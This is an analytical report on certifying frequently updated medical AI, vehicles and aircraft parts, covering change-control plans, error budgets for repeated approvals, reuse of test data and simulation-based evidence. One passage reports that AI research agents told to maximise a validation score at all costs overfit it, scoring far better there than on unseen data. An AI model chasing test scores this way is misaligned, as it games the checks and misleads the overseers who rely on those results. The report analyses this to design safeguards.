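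Users can't always see what a plan allows. Dabek and colleagues checked the 43 plans for a list of changes, a test protocol, an impact assessment and a scheme for notifying users, and found all four reported in 72 percent.

### Japan and the EU

Japan had a statutory scheme for change plans before the US did. The scheme, IDATEN (Improvement Design within Approval for Timely Evaluation and Notice), took effect in September 2020 under amendments to the country's medical products law. A manufacturer asks the authorities to confirm its change plan. When it later makes a change within the plan, it notifies them instead of applying for approval. In the US, the manufacturer only has to record such a change in its own files, unless the plan provides for notice. Notices take little effort to send and give the certifier a running count of changes, which the FDA lacks for 510(k) devices.

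The EU's AI Act requires a new conformity assessment, a check of the product against the rules, whenever someone makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk AI system. Changes to a system that keeps learning don't count as substantial if the manufacturer fixed them in advance, at the first assessment, and described them in the technical documentation. Most AI that needs a notified body's review as a medical device is high-risk.

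*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how much detail the advance description needs. It also notes that "substantial modification" has no direct equivalent in EU device law, where notified bodies and the manufacturer's quality system deal with changes. A retrained model could therefore be exempt under the AI Act and still need a notified body's approval as a changed device. Under the Act as passed in 2024, the high-risk rules would apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to 2 August 2028 at the latest.

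### Generative AI and the competency proposal

Plans work best when a company can name its changes in advance, which is difficult with generative AI, such as a chatbot that advises patients on their symptoms. In August 2026, FDA asked for public comment on how to regulate these devices. Its discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, is not guidance, and it leaves open whether the agency has the legal power to do what the paper describes. The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

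A generative device accepts almost any input and may answer similar questions differently. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that the device's behaviour can shift when the manufacturer edits the prompts, the safeguards or the way the program looks up information. Many of these devices run on a foundation model, a general-purpose AI system that usually belongs to another company. That company may update the model on its own schedule, and the FDA asks how device makers could detect and respond to these updates.

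The paper's main proposal is modelled on how doctors qualify. A device would first take a benchmark, a large set of test cases run outside the clinic. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists the ten areas it could cover, including recognising emergencies, staying within the device's scope, calculating doses and working equally well for different groups of patients. Clinical confirmation would follow. Some devices could be run on old patient records, or alongside doctors who never see the device's answers. Riskier ones might need a prospective trial.

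The benchmark results would then serve as a baseline. After a change to the model or the prompts, the manufacturer would rerun the benchmark and compare the new results with the baseline. The certifier would approve a standard of performance rather than a list of changes. The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty at approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards.

Innolitics, which sells regulatory services to companies that make these devices, welcomes the trade. The US Chamber of Commerce is warier of the exam idea. Its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) asks for tests of the specific tasks a device performs, and objects to broad claims of "competency" that could imply human-like ability. Lenz (2026) argues in *Regulating a Moving Target* that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially verification and validation under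 new names. She adds that the paper never explains how manufacturers should work out the requirements on which their pass marks are based.

Lenz's second objection is more serious. Suppose a symptom checker handles 1,000 simulated emergencies without a dangerous mistake. By the 3/p rule, the certifier can be 95 percent confident that the mistake rate on emergencies like those is below 0.3 percent. If the device handles 100,000 real emergencies a year, it could still make up to 300 dangerous mistakes. Whether 300 is acceptable depends on what would have happened to those patients without the device, which rerunning the benchmark can't show.

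The comparison with doctors is also weaker than it looks. An exam tests a small part of what a doctor needs to know, and examiners rely on passing candidates to have a lot of ordinary judgement that it doesn't test. An updated model might keep its score but lose some ability that nobody thought to test. It might also have seen the questions during training. The FDA's paper warns that public benchmarks can leak into training data, so a certifier would need a private set of cases and have to keep replacing it.

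### Changes that nobody has specified

Section 515C does not seem to allow an open-ended plan under which a manufacturer could make any change that passed the tests. The law refers to "planned changes", and the FDA's 2024 draft warns companies against listing everything they might do. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* likewise concludes from the August 2025 guidance that a plan gives no blanket permission for autonomous learning or unrestricted replacement of the model.

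In practice the line is less clear, because when a company retrains a model, nobody knows beforehand which patients will get a different answer. Fibresolve's plan provided for a new model with three extra inputs, but the model's behavior only became clear in the test. A retraining plan lists a procedure and sets limits on the outcome, so it already covers changes that nobody has specified in detail.

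A plan could go further and fix only a performance envelope, a set of ranges that the product must stay within. The certifier would approve the envelope and accept any design that met it. This would cover far more changes than a list, because a new idea would not need a new plan.

The drawback is that the tests would have to catch every kind of failure. With a list, a reviewer can think about what each proposed change might break and ask for a test of that, but with an envelope the reviewer has to do this for changes that don't exist yet. An envelope that fixed only the strength, weight and bolt holes of the hydraulic-line bracket would have accepted the redesign that made the line crack. Adding stiffness to the envelope solves that problem, but the next redesign could worsen another property it leaves out.

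An envelope is easier to defend for diagnostic software like Fibresolve, which gives one answer per patient. A manufacturer can quickly rerun the entire product on hundreds of past cases and see whether accuracy has dropped. Most of the FDA's experience with plans comes from this kind of device, so that experience may be a poor guide to how plans would work for physical products.

Nothing in the law prevents a plan for a physical product, though. FDA staff said in the 2025 webinar that section 515C covers all types of device, with or without AI. The agency's 2024 draft proposes a policy for all of them and encourages companies to discuss plans for implants and life-sustaining devices early. According to JD Supra, a plan may suit changes to sterilisation, packaging or materials, and minor design changes to devices with premarket approval. N90 covers only software, but IMDRF notes that plans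 could extend to other medical technology.

For some hardware, a plan would be fairly simple. A catheter maker could get approval for any length between 20 and 40 centimetres by testing the shortest and the longest. If both are safe and the properties that matter change steadily with length, the lengths in between are safe too. The brackets an AI tool generates don't vary along a single dimension like this. Each has its own pattern of struts and holes, and no single one is the worst case for all the others, so the manufacturer would have to test every design it wanted to use.

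Suppose the maker of a syringe pump nevertheless obtained a plan for its motor bracket, with pass marks for strength, stiffness, vibration and fatigue. Each new bracket would skip an FDA review that might have taken months. It would still have to pass the eleven-and-a-half-day fatigue test, so a company with four test rigs could test about 125 designs a year, roughly as many as its design software could propose in three nights.

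## Controlling errors over a long series of approvals

The change control plans that FDA accepts let a manufacturer put update after update through the same tests. Each time, there is a small chance that a bad update will pass, and with enough updates, the chance that at least one does becomes large.

### The arithmetic of repeated tests

Suppose a test wrongly passes 5 percent of harmful changes. A certifier might accept that risk for one change. But if a manufacturer submits 50 harmful changes, 2.5 will pass on average, and the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^50, or 92 percent.

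A stricter test can compensate. If it wrongly passes only 0.1 percent of harmful changes, the chance that any of the 50 gets through falls to about 5 percent. But a stricter test also rejects more good changes unless it uses more data. To keep an 80 percent chance of passing an improvement of a given size, the number of cases has to grow in proportion to (z + 0.84)², where z is 1.64 for a 5 percent error rate and 3.09 for 0.1 percent. Lowering the error rate from 5 to 0.1 percent therefore takes about 2.5 times the data, so a test that needed 400 patients now needs 1,000.

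The data needed for each test grows slowly as the error rate falls further. Guarding against 500 harmful changes instead of 50 requires an error rate of 0.01 percent per test and about a third more patients in each. Running ten times as many tests is the larger burden.

In practice, only some of the changes developers submit are harmful. If 5 of the 50 are harmful, the 5 percent test lets at least one through 23 percent of the time. But nobody knows beforehand how many will be harmful, and a design tool that can easily propose hundreds of variations will probably increase that number.

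### Margins that add up

Many updates aim to make a product cheaper or faster, so the manufacturer only has to show that the new version is no less safe or accurate. Because no test can show that two versions are exactly equal, certifiers set a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss of safety or accuracy that still counts as "no worse".

The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) describes trials that estimate the difference between a new drug and an existing one, with a 95 percent confidence interval. The new drug passes if the whole interval lies above minus the margin, where the margin is the largest acceptable loss of benefit. A drug whose true loss equals the margin passes 2.5 percent of the time. The agency wants companies to choose the margin before the trial, based on the loss that patients could accept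 rather than on what an affordable trial could meet.

In the agency's example, older trials show that the existing drug beats a placebo by 10 to 16 points. A margin of 4 points then preserves at least (10 − 4)/10, or 60 percent, of that benefit.

Beryl and Vach (2011), in *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?*, describe bio-creep as the problem that arises when a slightly worse drug becomes the comparison for the next one. Three drugs in a row that each lost the full 4 points allowed could leave patients 2 points worse off than with a placebo. This is very unlikely, because each drug would have only a 2.5 percent chance of passing.

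Drugs with smaller losses pass much more easily. A trial large enough to pass an equally good drug 90 percent of the time has a 37 percent chance of passing one that is 2 points worse. A developer who tried 14 such drugs in turn could expect about five to pass, and those five could erase the whole 10-point benefit.

The same thing can happen with physical devices. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins*, a review of cardiology trials, found that comparisons of stents or heart valves from different manufacturers often used relative margins above 1.5, which allow risk to increase by more than 50 percent. The review warns of bio-creep when makers test each generation only against the previous one. How often treatments decline this way is harder to establish, but *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, an observational study of registered and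 published trials, concluded that margins don't prevent a decline on average.

Careless testing raises the risk of approving a worse product because it makes two products look more alike than they are. According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, if 10 percent of participants switch to the other treatment, the chance of wrongly passing a worse treatment can rise from 2.5 percent to between 8 and 10 percent. Mislabelled scans could similarly obscure differences between two versions of a diagnostic program.

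*A victim of its own progress*, a paper on migraine drugs, recommends basing margins partly on the original placebo-controlled trials instead of only on the latest head-to-head comparison. The best-known work on approving software updates also centers on a fixed reference point.

### Six policies for approving updates

*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulates a diagnostic program whose developer keeps proposing new versions, good or bad. New patient cases arrive at every step, and an automatic policy uses them to decide which versions to approve.

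They call a new version acceptable compared with an older one if it loses no more than the margin on any measure and improves on at least one. The measures were sensitivity and specificity, each with a margin of 0.05. This is a sensible test for one update because it lets a developer trade a little of one measure for a gain in the other.

The simulated developer produced drift by alternating between two kinds of update. One lost 0.025 on the first measure and gained 0.0125 on the second, and the other did the reverse. Each update is acceptable compared with the version just before it, but each pair lowers both measures by 0.0125. After 20 updates, both have fallen by 0.125, which is 2.5 times the margin. Perfect measurement would not prevent this, because none of the individual approvals is a mistake.

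Comparing each update with the original stops this decline at the second update. By then, both measures are 0.0125 below where they started, so the new version is no better than the original on either and fails.

The table gives the specificity of the last approved version under each policy. Sensitivity was nearly the same. In one simulation, the updates steadily got worse, as described above. In the other, they improved for 15 steps, then alternated between getting worse and getting better every ten steps.

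| Policy | When it approves an update | Steadily worse | Better, then alternating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Never | 0.787 | 0.697 |
| Blind | Always | No better than guessing | 0.712 |
| Reset | If acceptable compared with the last approved version | 0.719 | 0.801 |
| Baseline | If acceptable compared with the original | 0.778 | 0.749 |
| BAC | If acceptable compared with every earlier approved version, within an error budget | 0.781 | 0.799 |
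| BABR | As for BAC, but real improvements add to the budget | 0.782 | 0.799 |

Only Blind and Reset allowed the steady drift. Baseline prevented it but did badly when the product improved first, because a later version could lose most of those gains and still compare well with the poor original. The 510(k) route works like Baseline between clearances and like Reset from one clearance to the next.

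### Error budgets

The BAC policy is named after the bad approval count. Feng and colleagues call an approval bad if the new version is unacceptable compared with any version approved before it. The policy limits the expected number of bad approvals in any 15 consecutive steps to 0.2. Each version's test uses a share of this error budget, and the shares in any 15-step window can't add up to more than 0.2. If 15 tests split the budget equally, each has an error rate of about 1.3 percent. A share returns to the budget once its test falls outside the window.

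A new version must pass a comparison with every earlier approved version, starting with the oldest, and is rejected at the first failure. The added comparisons don't use up more of the error budget, because a bad version would have to pass all of them to be approved.

BABR (bad approval and benchmark ratios) is for developers whose products keep improving. A benchmark is an approved version that has proved better than the previous benchmark, with no margin allowed. The policy limits the number of bad approvals relative to the number of benchmarks, so each new benchmark increases the developer's error budget. It also limits how many benchmarks are false. If the policy counted approvals instead of benchmarks, a developer could increase the budget without improving the product, by switching back and forth between two versions that were each acceptable compared with the other.

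A budget for every 15 steps still lets bad approvals add up over a product's life, allowing about 2.7 over 200 steps. A single budget for the product's whole life would eventually leave so little for each test that almost nothing could pass. Feng and colleagues suggest that experts review the product thoroughly every couple of years, with an automatic policy for the updates in between.

Error control also delays good updates. In one simulation, every proposal over 20 steps improved both measures by 4 percentage points. Blind approved 18 updates, Reset about 3.4, and BAC and BABR about three each. All four ended with a sensitivity of about 0.80, but BAC and BABR took longer to reach it. Average sensitivity over the run was 0.790 under Blind, 0.771 under Reset, 0.757 under BABR and 0.753 under BAC, compared with 0.682 with no updates. BAC and BABR achieved about two thirds of Blind's gain in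 average sensitivity.

When the developer instead retrained the same model on a growing set of patients, average sensitivity was 0.922 under Blind, 0.840 under Reset and 0.825 under both BAC and BABR. Most of the loss relative to Blind came from testing updates at all, and the error budget added little. This loss seems a reasonable tradeoff for preventing drift, although the results come from simulations with 50 runs each, and a company with rarer or smaller improvements might lose more.

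### Using the same test data again

In most of these simulations, the policy received at least 200 new patient cases at every step. Few hospitals can supply that many for every update, so manufacturers reuse old cases, as Fibresolve's maker did with its 300 patients.

Reusing a test set is dangerous because the developer learns something about it from each result. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (Sun, Zeng and Wang, 2026) describes an extreme example, a program that always passes because it gives the right answer for every stored test case, even though it is wrong on all others.

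If a developer tests 50 equally good designs and the measurement error is one point, the best scorer will look about 2.2 points better than it really is, even if nobody cheats. Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, measured this effect on five collections of prediction tasks. When a developer accepted every update that improved the validation score, between 12.5 and 25.6 percent of the accepted updates were no better, or worse, on new data. Among gains of half a point or less, 38 to 64 percent were false, compared with at most 4 percent of gains above two points. Sunaryono's stricter rule, which chose each update on one part of the data, judged it on another and required a minimum gain, cut the share of false improvements to at most 1.7 percent.

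*Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022), which has four FDA co-authors, simulates a developer who deliberately exploits the test set. The starting model was already the best possible, so all 50 proposed changes were harmful. The developer learned only whether each change passed on a test set of 100 cases, and kept changing the model in whatever direction had passed. Testing each change at a 10 percent error rate approved at least one bad change in 75 percent of runs. By the end, the tests indicated that the model had improved by at least 0.02 on a 0-to-1 accuracy score, when it had declined by 0.025.

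A yes-or-no answer is useful because it limits what the developer can learn from each test. Each history of passes and failures leads to one next proposal, so in a series of 15 tests, only 2^15 − 1, or 32,767, different tests could ever come up. Statisticians can treat these as a list fixed in advance and divide the error budget among them. An equal split of a 10 percent budget gives each test an error rate of about 0.0003 percent, which few real improvements could meet on a test set of ordinary size.

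The method in the 2022 paper gets more from the error budget by moving an update's share to later tests once that update passes. This is valid because the guarantee limits the chance of making even one wrong approval. A correct approval uses none of that chance, and after a wrong one the guarantee has already failed, so later mistakes can't make it fail again.

In a simulation with 800 test cases and mostly good updates, an equal split led to two approved updates on average and recycling led to 4.5. Two refinements that account for the similarity of successive models led to 5 and 5.5. The refinement that reached 5.5 requires the developer to write down an updating procedure in advance, and it works better the more closely the real updates follow it. Developers therefore have a statistical reason to plan changes ahead, separate from the regulatory ones.

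### Newer methods

Researchers have since extended these ideas, often for AI systems that modify themselves. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) let a language model propose up to eight changes to a classifier in each of 200 rounds, and judged all of them on the same 2,000 cases. Keeping the best scorer each time accepted about 390 changes over 30 runs, 75 of which brought no real improvement. Splitting the error budget equally accepted no false changes but raised accuracy by only 2.35 percentage points. The paper's own rule also accepted no false changes, and it raised accuracy by 7.02 points, almost the same as the 7.04 from keeping the best scorer. This rule allocates more of the budget to early rounds, when large improvements are still available, and gives each first-round candidate 50 times its equal share.

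Some methods control the error in each decision but not over the whole series. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) treats a test as a sequence of bets. The tester starts with a stake of one unit. Each time the old and new versions give different results, the tester bets half the stake that the new one is right, and accepts the change if the stake reaches 20 units. A useless change reaches 20 at most 5 percent of the time, however long the test continues. The tester can therefore stop early, but 50 useless changes could still produce an average of 2.5 false approvals, the same as with an ordinary test.

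A budget can also last indefinitely if later updates get smaller shares. Sun, Zeng and Wang give update number r a share proportional to 1/r². The total stays within a fixed limit because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... adds up to π²/6. With a lifetime budget of 0.5 percent, the first update gets about 0.3 percent and the tenth about 0.003 percent. By their formula, the hundredth update needs only about 2.4 times as much test data as the first.

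A test of this method used an AI program that decides whether one drug product delivers the same dose as another. The program should wrongly approve a product at most 5 percent of the time. When nobody checked its updates, the rate of wrong approvals reached 9.8 percent, but with the check it stayed below 4.6 percent. The best valid updates made the program better at recognizing equivalent products, and the check kept 82 percent of that gain. The check requires a computer that can simulate as many new drug studies as it needs.

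When fresh cases are real patients, finding the right answer for each one is expensive. Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, points out that a case can affect the comparison only if the old and new versions give different answers. Fibresolve's two versions disagreed about ten of 300 patients, so their overall accuracy on that group could differ by at most 3.3 percentage points, whatever the true diagnoses. In Balachandran's experiments, labelling only a sample of the disagreements took a median of 327 labelled cases, compared with 2,906 when labelling cases at random. *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (2025) applies the same idea to trials, reusing earlier results where the old and new models agree so that fewer patients need to be recruited.

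Balachandran's method also keeps one error budget across an unlimited series of updates. But each certificate confirms only that the update's loss is below a tolerance. Twenty correct certificates with a tolerance of one percentage point could together allow a loss of nearly 20 points, so a certifier would still have to compare new versions with the original.

Some evidence suggests that reusing validation data is less dangerous than the theory implies. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had AI research agents improve models on eight tasks, repeatedly using the same validation data. The agents overfitted very little, and yes-or-no feedback worked as well as full scores. However, when given access to the validation data and told to maximise the score at all costs, the agents scored more than 10 percent better on it than on unseen data at 38 of 102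 checkpoints. A manufacturer that can't ship an update until it passes has a strong incentive to chase the score, so I would not expect certifiers to see so little overfitting by default.

### Stable populations, measurable outcomes and many cases

These rules work only if past cases are a good guide to future ones. In another of the 2019 simulations, patients changed over time so that updates that were worse on average looked better at certain moments. BAC approved some of them, and specificity ended at 0.632, compared with 0.772 for the original version. *Learning, Potential, and Retention* (Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues, all FDA staff, 2026) proposes three measurements for this situation: how much an update improves results on current data, how much the change in data alone shifts performance, and how much of its earlier ability the model keeps. These measurements help a reviewer tell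 a better model from an easier set of patients, but they don't restore the guarantee.

The outcome also has to be measurable soon enough to matter. Feng, Emerson and Simon mention a blood test for early cancer that its developers were checking against diagnoses made within 30 months. A company that updated the test monthly would have released about 30 versions before it had complete results for the first. The test result can also change how doctors treat a patient, which makes it hard to know what would have happened otherwise.

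Crash and fatigue tests take place under fixed laboratory conditions and give measurable results, so neither of those problems rules them out, but they produce too few cases. Even at 200 cases per step, as in some of the simulations, a carmaker would have to crash 200 cars for every update. At eleven and a half days per fatigue test, a company with four rigs would need about 19 months to run 200 tests.

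Some physical tests could use an error budget. If identical brackets vary by about 5 percent in breaking strength, engineers can break 13 of the old design and 13 of the new to detect a 5 percent loss 80 percent of the time, with a 5 percent false-alarm rate. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1 percent takes 31 of each. This is practical for a cheap part, since breaking a bracket takes minutes.

Comparing every version with the original takes little effort, even where statistics can't help. If a bracket gets 5 percent weaker with each redesign and the certifier requires every version to keep at least 90 percent of the original's strength, the third redesign fails, at about 86 percent. The manufacturer only needs to keep a reliable record of the original's strength and the test method.

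## Replacing physical tests with simulation and proof

Crash and fatigue tests yield too few cases for an error budget, but simulation can produce as many as needed. An engineer with a good model of a bracket can simulate loading a thousand different shapes to failure overnight, without making any of them. Certifiers already accept some simulation evidence, but the manufacturer must first show how far the model's predictions can differ from the behavior of a real bracket.

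### How a calculation becomes evidence

FDA's *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023) recommends a nine-step framework that follows V&V 40, a 2018 standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. The framework starts with a narrow question about the device. Pathmanathan (2024), who presented the guidance in an FDA webinar, warned against questions as broad as "Is the device safe?" A better question is whether a device will resist fatigue fracture under the worst radial loads it is likely to meet, such as those from an artery squeezing a stent. The manufacturer then states the context of use, meaning what the model will calculate and what other evidence, such as bench tests, will accompany it.

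How good the model has to be depends on how heavily the decision relies on it and how much harm a wrong decision could do. Together these make up the model risk, which the manufacturer uses to set its targets. For example, it might compare the model with bench tests of one sample, several, or enough for a statistical conclusion. The FDA doesn't prescribe a level for any kind of device, so a reviewer has to judge whether the evidence is good enough. In the 2021 draft of the guidance, which Lenz (2022) describes, the agency complained that submissions "often lack a clear rationale for why models can be considered credible".

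To test an aircraft seat, a manufacturer straps a dummy into it and stops it violently on a sled. Instruments record the loads and a head injury score, which must not exceed 1,000. The FAA's *Methodology for Dynamic Seat Certification by Analysis* (2018) allows simulation to replace some of these tests, and EASA accepts the same method, according to Sassofia's *EASA Aircraft Seat Certification Considerations* (2022).

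Engineers first verify that the program solves its equations accurately. A crash simulation divides the seat into small elements and time into short steps. Each step has to be shorter than the time sound takes to cross the smallest element, or the calculation can become unstable. Sound crosses a 5-millimetre steel element in about a microsecond, so simulating a fifth of a second takes about 200,000 steps. Engineers can lengthen the steps by adding imaginary mass to the smallest elements, but the FAA recommends adding no more than 5 percent to critical parts. They also repeat the calculation with finer elements until the answer stops changing much.

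The company then validates the model against sled tests of a real seat. Peak loads and deformations should normally agree within 10 percent, and head injury scores within 100 points. The company and the FAA can agree on other limits, and a model that misses a limit isn't automatically excluded. Adjusting a model until it matches a test is calibration, which gives no confidence about untested conditions. The FAA also refuses to accept a model validated only against another validated model.

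Even physical tests of the same seat can give different head injury scores, and the FAA assumes that these scores typically vary by 200 points either way. If 200 points is three standard deviations, one standard deviation is about 67 points. For 95 percent confidence that the true score is below 1,000, the predicted score must be below 1,000 − 1.645 × 67, or about 890. With one type of dummy, the manufacturer also subtracts from that maximum any underestimate it found during validation. If the model predicted 800 and the test measured 850, later predictions must not exceed 840.

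A simulation model is valid only for conditions similar to the tests used to validate it. A company can't use tests of a four-legged aircraft seat to validate a model of a three-legged one, or forward crashes to validate a model of vertical ones. If nothing broke in the validation tests, the FAA has little confidence that the model can predict breakage. This matters for AI-designed parts, whose unusual shapes may fail in ways that no earlier test produced.

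### Where simulation has replaced a test

For seats, simulation can replace the sled test only when a manufacturer changes a design that has already passed one, so it is a form of delta certification. The FAA also limits how much strength a change may remove. If a critical part can carry 40 percent more load than it needs to, a redesign may cut that margin to 30 percent but no further. If an optimiser trimmed it to 5 percent, the seat would probably need another sled test. Because the limit is measured from the margin of the tested design, a series of small reductions can't get around it.

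Simulation has also replaced some flight testing of radomes, the domes that cover satellite antennas on top of airliners. A badly shaped dome can disturb the airflow and make the aircraft vibrate. The FAA and EASA accept airflow simulation as evidence that an aircraft still meets the vibration rule with a dome added. Bekemeyer, Geisbauer and colleagues (2025) cite the Airbus A330-200 series and the Boeing 737-8 as examples in *Challenge Problem Overview for the Certification by Analysis Uncertainty Quantification Discussion Group*. They add that bird strikes are among the threats that usually determine how strong a dome must be, and that engineers may still have to run physical tests for those threats.

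The Airbus A380 shows how large the error can be on a whole structure. In February 2006 engineers bent the wings of a test airframe to test whether they could carry 1.5 times the highest load expected in service. A wing broke at about 1.45 times that load, roughly 3 percent short. Airbus reinforced the design. Instead of breaking a second airframe, it used its computer model, corrected with measurements from the test, to show that the new version would reach 1.5. The A380 received its type certificate ten months after the failure, which would have been very little time to build, instrument and break another pair of wings. The failed test also made the model more credible than a pass would have, because engineers could compare the predicted break with a real one.

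Simulation is much weaker near a stall, when air separates from the wing. Juan Alonso of Stanford told Button (Aerospace America, 2022) that the usual method and a more detailed one differ by 10 to 15 percent in their estimates of maximum lift. Stall speed is inversely proportional to the square root of maximum lift, so an error of that size changes the estimated stall speed by 5 to 7 percent, or six to eight knots for an aircraft that stalls at 120 knots. The two methods agree for steady cruising flight.

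Flight tests are dangerous, and simulating them beforehand can save lives. In 2011 four people died when a Gulfstream G650 stalled during a take-off test. US investigators concluded that a simulation or similar analysis could have shown Gulfstream that its target speed was too low. Button reports that flight tests for a new airliner typically take 12 to 18 months. Boeing's chief aerodynamicist for commercial aircraft hoped that analysis would eventually replace half of the flights, which might save six to nine months if time fell in proportion.

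Replacing physical tests with simulation is still some way off in aircraft certification. NASA's *A guide for aircraft certification by analysis* (Mauery and colleagues, 2021) sets out a long-term path, and Alonso, one of its writers, considers it essential to quantify the uncertainty in each prediction. In *Development Strategies for Uncertainty Quantification to Enable Aircraft Certification by Analysis*, Schaefer, Bekemeyer and colleagues (2024) expect certification by analysis to be more widely used between 2040 and 2050 if researchers overcome the remaining obstacles. Bekemeyer and colleagues list 21 sources of uncertainty for a single radome, including differences between the drawings and the finished part. They have asked other teams to work through the problem and present results in January 2027. The exercise doesn't cover how much confidence a certifier should require, because the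 authorities have yet to agree on it.

*Conditions for the use of virtual testing methods* (2022), an annex to the EU's vehicle approval regulation, lists the tests that a manufacturer may replace with simulation. They include tests of the dimensions of steps and handholds, the strength of door latches, and the resistance of the bars that stop a car from sliding under a lorry. The approval authority must agree first, and the manufacturer must validate its method against physical tests. *Simulation Credibility* (2026), by the Czech simulation company SVS FEM, gives a longer list that includes stability control and automatic emergency braking.

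Simulation matters most for automated driving, where 100 test cars would need 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated. Enough computers could cover that distance in days, but only in situations the simulator's builders thought to include. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) therefore sets out principles for judging whether simulation tools are credible. The Dutch vehicle authority, the European Commission's research centre and Siemens, which sells simulation software, tried these principles on an automated parking system and then wrote a handbook for carmakers.

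These methods could help certifiers handle frequent design changes, because a company that has validated a model once can use it for many similar changes. The gain shrinks if each new design lies outside the tested range, or if the certifier has to spend time learning to trust each company's software. Willem Doeland of EASA told Button that the agency lacks the resources to build that knowledge itself, so it encourages software developers to write their own quality standards.

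### AI surrogates

To make a surrogate, engineers run a conventional simulator on perhaps several hundred designs and train an AI model to predict the results. The surrogate reproduces the simulator's errors and adds its own. BeyondMath's car model came within 2 percent of the conventional method, which is itself a calculation and not a physical measurement. If the conventional method can be 10 percent above the physical result, and the surrogate 2 percent above that, the surrogate can be about 12 percent too high.

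The usual rules don't fit surrogates, machine-learning models trained on the output of a physics model, very well. Pathmanathan classes them as hybrids, and the FDA guidance covers only the physics part, so a manufacturer can use it to justify the simulator but not the surrogate. Under the FAA's seat method, a company would have to validate a surrogate directly against sled tests rather than against a validated simulator. The FAA also expects a company to revalidate when it changes software versions, which would presumably apply every time the company retrained the surrogate.

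Staying in range is also harder with a surrogate. Suppose engineers train one on brackets between 3 and 10 millimetres thick, then use it to analyse a bracket that is 1 millimetre thick. A conventional simulator would still solve the equations for the thin bracket, though perhaps inaccurately. The surrogate has only the pattern it learned from thicker brackets, so it may return a wrong answer that looks as precise as a right one. Alonso prefers to keep the physics model and use machine learning to improve the parts that rely on estimates.

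Surrogates are still useful for design. A company can use one to narrow a million ideas down to a hundred, run the full simulation on those, and test the best few physically. JetZero, a US start-up designing an airliner whose wings blend into its body, has AI agents that change the design and send each version to aerodynamic analysis without an engineer's help. Its chief executive speaks of "running a million conceptual designs" in an article reprinted in JDA Aviation Technology Solutions' *BWB and AI* (2026). These are early concepts, and JetZero would still have to certify the one it chose. Problems arise when a company treats the prediction it used to pick the winning design as evidence about that design.

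### Why the winning design is usually overrated

An optimiser picks the design with the best predicted result. That design is likely to be good, but the simulator is also likely to overestimate its quality. The same thing happens when a developer picks the candidate that scores best on a reused test set, except that the simulator's error comes from its model of the physics, and new data for the same model won't remove it.

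Suppose the real strengths of the candidate brackets average 100 with a standard deviation of 5, and the simulator's errors average zero with the same standard deviation. For a bracket picked at random, the prediction falls within 10 points of the real strength about 95 percent of the time, so the simulator would look good under a 10 percent tolerance like the FAA's. Predictions include the errors, so they vary more than real strengths, with a standard deviation of √(5² + 5²), or 7.1. Since the errors vary as much as the real strengths, on average only half of any predicted advantage is real.

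| Designs searched | Predicted strength of the winner | Average real strength of the winner | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0 |
| 100 | 117.7 | 108.9 | 8.9 |
| 1,000 | 122.9 | 111.5 | 11.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 134.4 | 117.2 | 17.2 |

Searching more designs produces stronger brackets, but the overestimate of their strength grows at the same rate. If a bracket has to reach 115, the best of 1,000 designs appears to pass comfortably but has about an 84 percent chance of falling short.

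The example assumes that each design's error is independent of the others. In practice similar designs share errors, so a thousand variations on one shape give the optimiser fewer than a thousand chances to find an error that makes a design look stronger than it is. But shared errors can also be worse than independent ones. If a simulator overestimates the strength of thin, curved struts, the optimiser will keep adding them. Validation on ordinary brackets, which have no such struts, wouldn't reveal the problem.

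The most reliable remedy is to build the winning design and test it until it breaks. In the example, a company could test the 20 designs with the highest predictions and keep the strongest, which would have an average strength of about 115 if the tests were exact, compared with 111.5 if the company trusted the simulator. Breaking 20 brackets takes an afternoon, but fatigue testing them on four rigs would take about two months. If the engineers use the results to correct the simulator and search again, they need fresh tests for the next winner.

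Physical tests are the most convincing check on a simulation when nobody can adjust the model to fit them. Under the *Supporting Protocol Crash Protection Virtual Testing* from Euro NCAP, which rates new cars for safety but doesn't approve them, carmakers submit their simulation results at least two weeks before the physical sled tests. A certifier could ask for the same whenever a manufacturer wanted to rely on a simulated result.

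Another remedy is to subtract a penalty for uncertainty, as the FAA does when it lowers the limit for head injury scores from 1,000 to 890. The penalty has to be larger when the company searches more designs. Deducting 1.645 standard deviations, or 8.2 points in the example, protects against 95 percent of errors in a design chosen before the simulation. For the best of 1,000 designs, the same protection requires a deduction of nearly 18 points. A certifier would therefore need to know how many designs the company searched, which a report on the winning design alone might not include. Some optimisers estimate the uncertainty of each prediction and avoid designs they can't predict well. This keeps the search closer to designs that engineers have tested, provided the uncertainty estimates are right.

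Engineers can also run the winner through a second model. If its errors were independent of the first's, it would predict about 111.5 on average, and engineers would see the 11-point drop and know to doubt the first prediction. Real models are rarely that independent, because even programs from different companies may use the same material data and simplified equations. A second model is therefore more useful for rejecting a design than for approving one, and the FAA's rule against validating one seat model with another reflects this.

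### Machine-checked proof

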